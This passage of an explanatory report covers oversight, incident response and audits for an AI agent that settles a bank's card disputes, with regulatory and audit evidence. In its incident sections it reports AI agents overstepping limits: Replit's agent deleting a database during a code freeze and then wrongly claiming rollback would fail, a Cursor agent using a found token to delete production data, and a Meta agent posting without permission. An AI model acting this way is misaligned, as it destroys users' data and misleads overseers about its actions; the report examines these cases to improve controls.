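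Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review time falls while approvals stay constant, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use to judge performance, and that any measure loses value once people aim for it. An auditor should compare several measures and give most weight to the planted errors, provided someone outside the card department wrote them and chose when to plant them.

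### When software or sampling works better

Reading all 10,000 disputes takes 2,500 hours a month. If a clerk costs the bank $40 an hour, the bank spends $100,000 to prevent at most 50 errors. At $80 each, those errors would cause $4,000 of harm. This comparison leaves out the legal cost of wrongful refusals, but the bank can still use those hours better.

Software can enforce a rule more consistently than a clerk when the rule is precise enough to write as code, as the refund deadline is. Such limits also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools from anything it could damage as safe but high-maintenance, because engineers must configure each new capability.

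For errors that need judgement, the bank can hold only suspicious decisions for approval. The automated grader described earlier flags 239 disputes a month, including 40 of the 50 serious errors. Reading these takes about 60 hours, and one in six contains a serious error, so the clerks have more reason to stay alert. If they catch 80% of the errors they see, they stop 32 and the remaining error rate is 0.18%. Clerks who read everything and catch 30% leave a rate of 0.35% and do about 40 times as much work.

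This arrangement depends on the grader, which misses 10 serious errors that the clerks then never see. The bank should plant some errors ahead of the grader and count how many get past both the grader and the clerks, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes for AI developers. It should also have people read a random sample of the unflagged files. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination for US food assistance. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met the error target if the AI flagged all detectable errors, and 17 did if it flagged 60% of them. When people also did ordinary reviews, the numbers were 27 and 25.

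Reviewing a random sample after the decision prevents almost no errors, since a sample of 300 files contains only one or two of the month's 50 serious errors. It suits decisions that the bank can reverse, because it measures the error rate and gives reviewers time to read each file carefully.

Requiring a person to approve every action makes most sense when the actions are few, costly and hard to undo, such as refunds above $200. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants companies to send only high-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers out. A fraudster could file hundreds of weak claims above $200 to tire the clerks before filing the one they want paid. The bank can limit how many claims each clerk approves in a day and hold the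 remaining refunds until someone has time to read the claims.

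## What should a company do when an AI system causes harm?

Some of the dispute agent's errors will get past the software limits, the grader and the clerks, and reach customers. Most companies already have a plan for cyberattacks that they can adapt. The main US guidance is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3, 2025). It treats governing, identifying and protecting as preparation, and detecting, responding and recovering as the response. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, applies this scheme to AI.

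### How an AI incident differs from a break-in or an outage

NIST defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policies. All seven of its examples involve an attacker. The wrongful refusal of the $80 kettle claim fits this definition poorly, because the bank had authorised the agent to refuse claims, nobody broke in, and no data leaked. A lawyer could argue that the refusal violated the law and so meets the second half of the definition, but NIST's guide covers only cybersecurity events. A security team that received the complaint would probably send it back to the card department.

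CoSAI's list is wider and includes falling accuracy, harmful outputs and bias as well as attacks. A company should decide which list to use before an incident occurs.

| | Break-in | Outage | AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An intruder | A failed system | Possibly neither |
| First sign | Odd logins or network traffic | Customers can't use the service | A complaint, or an error in a sampled file |
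| Can staff repeat the fault? | Usually, once they know the method | Usually | Perhaps only in some runs |
| Harm | Stolen data or money | Everyone loses the service at once | Often many small wrong decisions |
| When it is over | The intruder has no access | The service is back | The error rate is within tolerance again |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly says that existing plans assume that a system behaves the same way each time, that engineers can patch the flaw, and that the evidence is in familiar places such as system logs. An agent may also do harm while doing its job. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) warns banks that an unexpected action an agent takes while pursuing its assigned goal can be hard to spot in real time.

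### From complaint to containment

The agent refused the kettle claim because it applied a 90-day limit, which the bank had raised to 120 days at midnight on 1 March. The agent settles about 13 disputes an hour. If claims for missing goods reported between day 91 and day 120 make up 1% of disputes, and the agent refuses all of them, it makes this mistake roughly once every seven and a half hours.

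The kettle customer's objection waits in a queue until 10 a.m. on 9 March, when a clerk notices the wrong rule. By then the agent has settled about 2,700 disputes and wrongly refused 27 people, who have lost $80 each, or $2,160 in total.

The bank needs a written list of events that trigger its incident response, or the clerk will correct only the one case. The list should include alarms from the monthly file review and fault notices from the vendor. It should also include errors like the one the clerk found, because the cause could affect other customers. NIST also wants companies to give outsiders a way to report incidents and to take those reports seriously.

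**Severity.** NIST advises prioritizing incidents by factors such as how critical the system is, how the incident affects operations and data, and how easily the company can recover, rather than handling them in order of arrival. For an agent, the bank should also consider how many people are affected and whether the errors share a cause.

| Level | What puts an incident here | Example | Who may stop the agent |
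|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm that nobody can undo, or that grows by the minute | It sends card details to strangers | Anyone on duty |
| 2 | Serious errors with a common cause | It applies an expired rule | Head of card disputes or the model-risk team |
| 3 | One serious error and no reason to expect others | It misreads one receipt | No stop needed; a clerk corrects the case |

The incident belongs at level 2 until someone shows otherwise, because an expired rule probably affected everyone the agent applied it to. At 10 a.m. the clerk knows of only one victim, which alone suggests level 3, but a rating based only on confirmed victims will usually understate the severity at first. NIST calls estimating an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of the response.

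**Containment.** Switching the agent off would stop the errors, but clerks would then have to settle about 320 disputes a day. At 15 minutes each, that is about 80 hours of work, or ten clerks, and $3,200 a day at $40 an hour, compared with about $260 a day in harm to customers from the fault. Sending only missing-goods claims to clerks would stop the same errors and, if those claims are a fifth of all disputes, would take two clerks. These figures exclude the legal cost of wrongful refusals. Diverting only those claims is safe only if the bank has identified the cause correctly, so it makes sense to stop the agent entirely for the first few hours and let it resume other disputes once the team has confirmed the cause.

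CoSAI's other options include disabling individual tools, restoring an earlier model and adding human approval. Restoring an earlier model is the standard remedy when trouble follows an update, and Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, written for that state's agencies, recommends it in that case. It would not help here because the fault is in the document search. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) distinguishes what the customer and the provider can each do. A bank can disable its application, but it may need the provider to return the model to a known-safe version or isolate the servers that run it. The contract should name a contact at the provider and state what that person may do.

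Few outside specialists can yet help a company contain a misbehaving AI agent. Cyber insurers offer a hotline to lawyers, forensic firms and publicists, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the technical skill of containment as still "nascent".

Someone also needs the authority to take a model offline. In CoSAI's sample table of roles, an incident commander is accountable for doing so, an engineer carries it out and the lawyers are consulted. Under the bank's own control, this job belongs to the head of card disputes, who may be reluctant to stop the agent because of the backlog, so it is sensible to let the model-risk team stop it as well.

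### Evidence and affected customers

The bank could now refresh the document index and have the agent working properly within minutes, but that would destroy the faulty index, which the team needs for a controlled replay. NIST acknowledges this conflict between returning to normal quickly and investigating thoroughly.

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests isolating the agent first by revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing connections and freezing its queues. The team then preserves the logs, conversations, retrieved documents and the agent's memory. *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) adds that the team must also investigate the agent's tool permissions and decision authority. The team should also record what it does and when, since its repairs change the system.

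Next the bank has to find everyone the fault harmed, most of whom will not have complained. Suppose it searches the audit trail for refusals that relied on version 6 of the rules and finds 24 of the 27. The search misses the other three because the software left the list of documents empty in those records. The bank doesn't know about these three, and if it reads 300 of the remaining files at random, it has about a 70% chance of seeing none of them. Even if the sample turns up no harmed customers, the bank could still have missed up to about 25.

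Reading a well-chosen group of claims works better. If the agent refused 30% of the roughly 540 missing-goods claims in the period, there are about 160 refusals, and clerks can read them all in 40 hours. They find the other three affected customers. The earlier search had therefore found 89% of those affected, a figure the bank can report and improve. The bank should also compare the two versions of the rules line by line, in case version 7 changed something else.

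### Cause, remedy and restart

NIST asks for underlying or systemic causes as well as the immediate one. The immediate cause here is an old document in the index. The underlying cause is that nobody was responsible for refreshing the index when the rules changed. An auditor would care most about a third failure. New refund rules were supposed to prompt a regression test, so either the bank skipped the test or the test contained no claim made between day 91 and day 120.

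This cause was easy to establish because it was outside the model. Other causes will often be harder to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that understanding of why agents fail remains limited. If controlled replays never reproduce an error, the team should record the cause as unknown. If it records a plausible but unconfirmed explanation instead, the bank might restart the agent after a repair that fixed nothing.

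The company should reopen all 27 disputes, pay what the rules allow, refund any interest or fees that resulted from the refusals, and write to the customers who never complained.

The new regression test should cover more than one kettle. It could include claims made on days 90, 91, 120 and 121, and check that the agent retrieves the rules in force on the day. If a fault had appeared in only 10% of replays, the team would need 29 clean replays as evidence of a repair. The bank can't count these test cases towards its 0.5% threshold, because it chose them for their connection with a known fault.

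CoSAI wants companies to check performance, safety and compliance before they put a system back into service. The bank should set the conditions for this before any incident. In this case, it might require that the team has reproduced and fixed the error, that the new tests pass, and that the bank has contacted the affected customers. If the cause is unknown, the bank could require a fresh test of the agent's error rate and a staged return, starting with 5% of disputes. One authorised person should be able to stop the agent alone, but restarting it should also require the agreement of someone outside the card department.

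### Targets that an auditor can check

The bank can set a target for each stage and compare it with what happened.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target | March incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Fault begins | Someone reports it | 3 days | 8 days 10 hours |
| Time to decide | Report | Order to stop | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time to stop | Order to stop | Agent's last decision | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
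| Affected customers found by the first search | – | – | 95% | 89% |
| Time to remedy | Report | Last affected customer paid | 10 days | 9 days |

The first three determine the damage:

extra errors = extra error rate × disputes per hour × (hours to detect + decide + stop)

For the March incident, this is 0.01 × 13.4 × 203, or about 27. Detecting the fault within a day would have spared about 24 customers, but stopping the agent instantly instead of in five minutes would have spared almost none.

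Stopping time matters much more when an agent acts quickly. If a fault made the dispute agent pay a $200 refund every 24 seconds, the bank would lose $30,000 an hour. OpenAI's *Control Room* gave a demanding example of a stopping time in November 2026. It describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. If the bank could stop its agent that fast, the agent would pay only one or two more refunds after the decision. But the system covers OpenAI's research computers, not the products that banks use, and the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide. A manager may take an hour to decide, so a company that quotes a stopping time should say when it starts counting.

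Rehearsals provide evidence on all these measures before real harm occurs. The bank could put an expired rule into a test copy of the agent, then check how long staff take to notice, whether they know whom to call, whether the switch works at three in the morning, and whether ten clerks are really available. A few successful drills are weak evidence that the switch is reliable, since even ten successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a switch that fails one time in four. An auditor should ask to see the records of failed drills, which are more informative.

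### Replit's agent, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. The app used a database of business executives. On 18 July 2025 he posted on X that the agent had deleted the entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown", when he had forbidden changes. According to SFist (2025), his screenshots showed that the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". The agent had also violated a standing instruction to show every proposed change first.

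The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work, but it did, and he recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin came to think the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had relied on the agent's account, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. The "panic" should be treated with the same caution, because it is a description the model generated afterwards, not a finding about the cause.

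Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X that an agent in development had deleted production data, said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and offered a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved rollback, and added a planning-only mode in which the agent can't change live code. The freeze had existed only as an instruction in a conversation, so Replit was right to enforce the database separation in software.

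Recovery can also destroy evidence. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback reverses both database changes and "AI conversation context". Anyone who restores a system this way should first save the conversation, which may be the best record of what the agent did. Lemkin's screenshots provided such a record.

### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was part of the programming tool Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a 30-hour timeline in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* before anyone had recovered the data. He reported that the same action had removed all the backups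 attached to the storage volume, and he blamed Cursor, the hosting company Railway and an industry that promotes AI safety faster than it delivers it.

According to Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to send a delete command to an old part of Railway's API. Railway's system treated the command like one from a customer's automated scripts. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a delete command sent through the API took effect immediately, with no undo option.

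Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data and changed the interface so that every deletion now waits 48 hours. Tom's Hardware read Railway's account as an admission of some responsibility. Crane and Railway both have an interest in where the blame falls, but their accounts complement each other, since Crane describes the loss and Railway explains why one command was enough to cause it.

A kill switch would not have helped, because there was nothing left to stop after a single command. With the 48-hour delay, the company has to notice the action within two days rather than prevent it. A bank's payment system could similarly hold each refund for a day before sending it. Staff who discovered a fault could then cancel the last day's refunds, but honest customers would have to wait longer for their money.

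### What caused the outages of November 2026?

Investigators can go wrong by deciding too soon who or what was responsible. From 12 November 2026, a series of failures affected Microsoft's email, US air traffic, Apple's payment service, a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) and several large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. On 17 November, Fortune ran a headline saying that the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI".

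A different explanation appeared the next day. Bank executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI models had found large numbers of security flaws and that hurried fixes for those flaws had overwhelmed their systems, according to a Washington Sun report based on three unnamed people and relayed in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner links botched patches to the NSA and banking outages. On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time security patching, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

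The patching explanation has better support than the rogue-AI one, though the support is uneven and strongest for the banks and the NSA. Most of the organisations involved blamed failed upgrades, none called its outage an attack, and officials said the failures were not connected. The patch load had also grown, with Microsoft fixing about 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

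"AI caused the outage" could mean that an AI system attacked the bank, that one wrote a bad patch, or that one found a flaw which people then fixed too fast. A bank would respond to the first by cutting off access and to the last by testing patches more carefully. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance defended the disruption from rushed fixes, telling Forlini that it is a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs.

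A smaller dispute at Meta in March 2026 raised the same problem. According to The Decoder, an AI agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without permission, an engineer followed it, and sensitive data were open for nearly two hours to staff who should not have had access. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer should have checked the answer, Futurism reports. The exposure happened because the agent posted without permission and the engineer didn't check its advice, so if an incident report named only one of these failures, the other would go unfixed.

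In the incident record, the team should keep observed facts separate from suspected causes and note when it adopted or dropped each suspicion. For example, if the dispute agent's error rate had jumped in the week of the outages, the bank might have suspected the agent's model. But a rushed patch that changed the date format in the transaction lookup could also have caused the jump.

### Reporting deadlines

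A bank may have to report an incident before it knows the cause. Four sets of rules matter most.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 36-hour rule | Banks supervised by the OCC, Federal Reserve or FDIC | A computer-security incident that materially disrupts the bank's services or operations, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened |
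| New York cybersecurity regulation | Firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services | An act or attempt to gain access to, disrupt or misuse systems, if it is likely to cause material harm, involves ransomware in a material part of the systems or requires notice to another authority | 72 hours after the firm determines that this has happened; 24 hours after any ransom payment |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and most other financial firms in the EU | A major incident involving information technology | First notice 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major and normally within 24 hours of noticing it; update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report a month after the update |
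| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

The US rule, in force since 2022, covers incidents that involve no attacker. When the agencies adopted it, their examples included a failed upgrade that causes widespread outages, so a bank hit by a bad patch in November 2026 may have had to report the incident. Technology suppliers covered by the rule must also tell their bank customers as soon as possible about disruptions likely to last four hours or more. New York's regulation covers state-chartered banks but not national ones, and its wording fits attacks and misuse much better than mistakes by an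 authorised agent.

DORA has applied since January 2025. An incident normally counts as major if it affects critical services and crosses two thresholds, such as 10% of the clients who use the service or €100,000 in costs. Smaller incidents with the same apparent cause can count together if they recur within six months.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and, as enacted, applies from 2 August 2026 unless postponed. A bank that uses someone else's high-risk system must inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident. If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on a provider, its Article 73 reports cover only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. Until they have told the authorities, providers may not alter a system in ways that could affect later analysis of the cause, which is another reason to copy the faulty index before changing it.

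The March incident would probably fall under none of the four, because it disrupted no service, involved no intruder, affected only 27 people and came from a system that is probably not high-risk. Most slow rises in wrongful refusals would also fall outside them, as would a dangerous payment that a clerk happened to catch. The bank may still face a deadline for resolving the customers' disputes. When a dispute counts as a billing error under US law, the card issuer must resolve it within two billing cycles and at most 90 days.

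Each of these reporting deadlines runs from when someone notices, determines or classifies the incident, so a bank with weak monitoring will have fewer deadlines to meet. An auditor who sees no reported incidents should ask for the internal register. It should include incidents that the bank doesn't have to report to any regulator, and record when each fault began and when the bank found it.

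## Is there evidence that audits and model controls reduce harm?

To show that a control reduces harm, researchers have to compare similar companies with and without it and count the harms in each group. Figures on AI audits mostly measure adoption instead, such as the number of companies that have published an audit. Banks offer somewhat better evidence, because they have had formal risk controls for longer and their losses eventually appear in their accounts.

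### The record in banking

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk function. A group scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's. Groups with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the risk function caused the better results, since a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans.

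The index also doesn't measure how well a bank validates its models. Outsiders can rarely link the quality of validation to losses, because banks keep validation reports confidential and their accounts don't show losses that validators prevented.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied German banks that calculated their capital requirements with their own models, which supervisors had to approve. Despite this approval, the banks systematically understated the risk of their loans, and those with more to gain understated it more.

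### How the London Whale model passed review

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades. Competitors called one trader the London Whale because his positions were so large.

In January 2012 the unit's value-at-risk, a forecast of its losses, rose above the unit's limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit for several days. On 30 January, nine months after supervisors issued SR 11-7, the bank's model reviewers approved a new model. It cut the unit's value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million, which brought the unit back under its limit without it selling any positions.

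JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. The reviewers called this error-prone but approved the model on the understanding that the unit would automate the process, which it never finished doing. They back-tested the model on only some of the trading days in a two-month period, because its developer said the unit lacked the data for a longer test.

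To measure how much a rate had moved, one of the spreadsheets mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so every affected movement looked half as large as it was. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The task force could not say exactly how much the error lowered the value-at-risk.

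Staff also had warnings from other sources. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) draws on more than 50 interviews and 90,000 documents. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*, the investigators found that in February 2012 another risk gauge had projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, which a key risk manager dismissed as "garbage". By 17 April the unit had been over one of its limits for 71 days and was exceeding it by 1,074%, or nearly twelve times the permitted exposure, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The Senate report also criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades, the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported.

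Opinions differ on whether the model's error was innocent. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) argues that the bank adopted the model knowing it would allow bigger bets. The error could also have been accidental and gone uncorrected because the result was convenient. If the risk figure had doubled without explanation, someone would probably have checked the formulas.

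Critics of model controls can fairly cite this case because the bank had an independent review and a written record of the weakness, and neither stopped the model. Defenders can reply, also fairly, that the bank never really applied the control, because the reviewers approved the model before anyone had properly tested it or fixed the weakness. The case is strong evidence that having a review process guarantees little, but one failure can't show how many bad models other reviews have stopped.

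JPMorgan withdrew the model in May 2012. Four months later it revised its value-at-risk calculation again, and the overall figure fell by 20%, according to Insider Monkey. The lower figure may have been correct, but a validator would want to compare it with the bank's later trading losses.

### What happened when AI audits became law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

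The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, calculated by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. As a behavioural control, Local Law 144 specifies a measure but sets no threshold and requires no action when the ratio is low. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 can therefore comply by publishing it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

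For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two companies can use identical software and only one needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

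Employers also seem to publish selectively. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, possibly most, fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad result can make financial sense because a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone win a discrimination claim larger than the maximum fine, which *Null Compliance* puts at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

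### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 116 audits they found covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

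The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. If x applicants are missing this information, the true selection rate of a group lies between two bounds:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose 30 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 30 were women, the selection rate for women could be from 40/130 (31%) to 70/130 (54%). Compared with the men's 50%, that gives an impact ratio between 0.62 and 1.08, so the audit can't show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test this way might be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed, more realistically, that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

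Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool in use. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so the impact ratios would tend to be close to 1 however biased the tool was. The law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can post an audit containing few or none of its own applicants. Some employers posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the earlier results.

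Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's design prevents researchers from telling whether it has reduced discrimination by employers, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

### Who checked the checkers

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of Local Law 144's enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

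The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools. This is weak evidence that employers behaved well, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

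In the Comptroller's comparison, two teams reviewed the same files, which makes it more informative than the number of published audits. A supervisor could test a bank's validators in the same way.

The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

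Other states' laws differ from New York's audit requirement. Connecticut's, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test even if they don't have to publish the results. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, so an employer there can't comply merely by disclosing a bad impact ratio.

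### What surveys can show

Surveys of financial firms also tend to count controls rather than results. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms in 2024, before most of them had AI agents. About 84% said someone was accountable for their approach to AI, but only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used.

Vendors' surveys warrant more caution. Wolters Kluwer, which asked US bankers about kill switches, sells compliance products to banks, and its survey recorded opinions. A more useful question would be how many AI systems a bank had withdrawn in the past year because they failed a test, since an auditor could check the answer.

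### Insurance as a test

Insurers have a financial reason to find out which controls prevent losses. If audited agents cause fewer claims, an insurer that knows this can charge their owners less and still make a profit.

Many insurers have so far preferred not to cover AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers may exclude AI because they can't estimate the losses, so an exclusion isn't evidence that the losses are large.

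Other insurers make cover depend on testing. Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla first assesses a customer's AI model, and the policy pays out if the model later causes harm by performing worse than it did in that assessment. For example, a chatbot's accuracy might fall from 95% to 85%. Products like this and AIUC's are too new to show whether good test scores predict small losses.

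An insurer will need many customers to detect whether companies with a certain control make fewer claims. Suppose 2% of companies without the control make a claim each year, compared with 1% of those with it. The insurer would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, at the usual 5% significance level.

Cyber insurance data already link particular security controls to actual losses. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for instance by removing unnecessary software and tightening settings, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helped mainly when companies required it for all their important systems. Marsh sells security advice as well as insurance,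 so it has an interest in the result, and companies that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways that also reduce incidents. Insurers could make the same comparison for AI controls once they have enough claims.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions. At JPMorgan, for example, a unit that needed a lower value-at-risk figure could get one by changing the model. The four-fifths rule gives vendors a similar incentive to adjust a hiring tool until its ratio reaches 0.8 and then stop looking for bias.

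The dispute agent's tolerance of 0.5% could have the same effect. The head of card disputes might have the agent pass every difficult case to clerks. The agent's error rate would fall, but customers would wait longer and might receive no better decisions. The bank can discourage this by also tracking the share of disputes that the agent hands over, which such gaming would increase. The bank can't anticipate every trick, which is a reason to have outsiders read some files without a checklist.

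Companies may also measure whatever is easiest. Local Law 144 requires ratios for race and sex but not for age or disability. It lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous people. Governments do this too. When the state Comptroller reviewed New York City's own use of AI in 2026, the city's technology office replied that its latest report had listed a record number of algorithmic tools, according to City & State New York (2026). A longer list helps people find systems to test, but doesn't show that any of them work well.

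Another objection is that paperwork replaces thought. JPMorgan's reviewers documented that the spreadsheets were error-prone, and recording the problem may have felt like dealing with it. But the bank's records later helped the task force trace the faulty formula and the decision to approve it. The bank could have kept the same records and required the problem to be fixed before approval.

### Who pays for the controls

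The cost is higher for small companies relative to their size. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told New York's city council that a new package of AI bills could impose heavy burdens without matching benefits for consumers. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, also cites a survey in which most of the state's small businesses were concerned about differing state rules. The survey measured concern rather than cost, but the basic complaint is sound, because testing a threshold takes about the same number of files whatever the company's size.

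For the bank with 10,000 disputes a month, the 150 hours needed to read 598 files cost $6,000, or 60 cents per dispute. A bank with 500 disputes a month would have to read all of them, which would cost $5,000, or $10 per dispute. Sampling 598 files from a whole year instead would cut the cost to about $1 per dispute, but a bad agent might run for a year before the bank found out.

Small banks could share the cost by pooling their test results, as employers do under Local Law 144. To avoid the same flaw, they would need to include some of each bank's own disputes and report them separately.

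### Audits that did reduce harm

The best evidence that audits can work comes from experiments in other fields. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Because each factory chose and paid its own auditor, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit regardless of the true level.

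For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual arrangement to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Both groups had compulsory audits, so the improvement came from the auditors' independence and the repeated measurements. Under Local Law 144, employers still choose and pay their auditors.

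Government inspections can also reduce harm. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar workplaces it had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. Those inspectors could impose fines and order repairs, whereas a published audit that requires no response relies on readers to put pressure on the company.

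Aviation provides weaker evidence. In 2024, airlines on the safety-audit register of IATA, the airline trade association, had about 0.9 accidents per million flights, compared with about 1.7 for other airlines. But safer airlines may be more likely to join the register, so the audits may account for only part of the difference.

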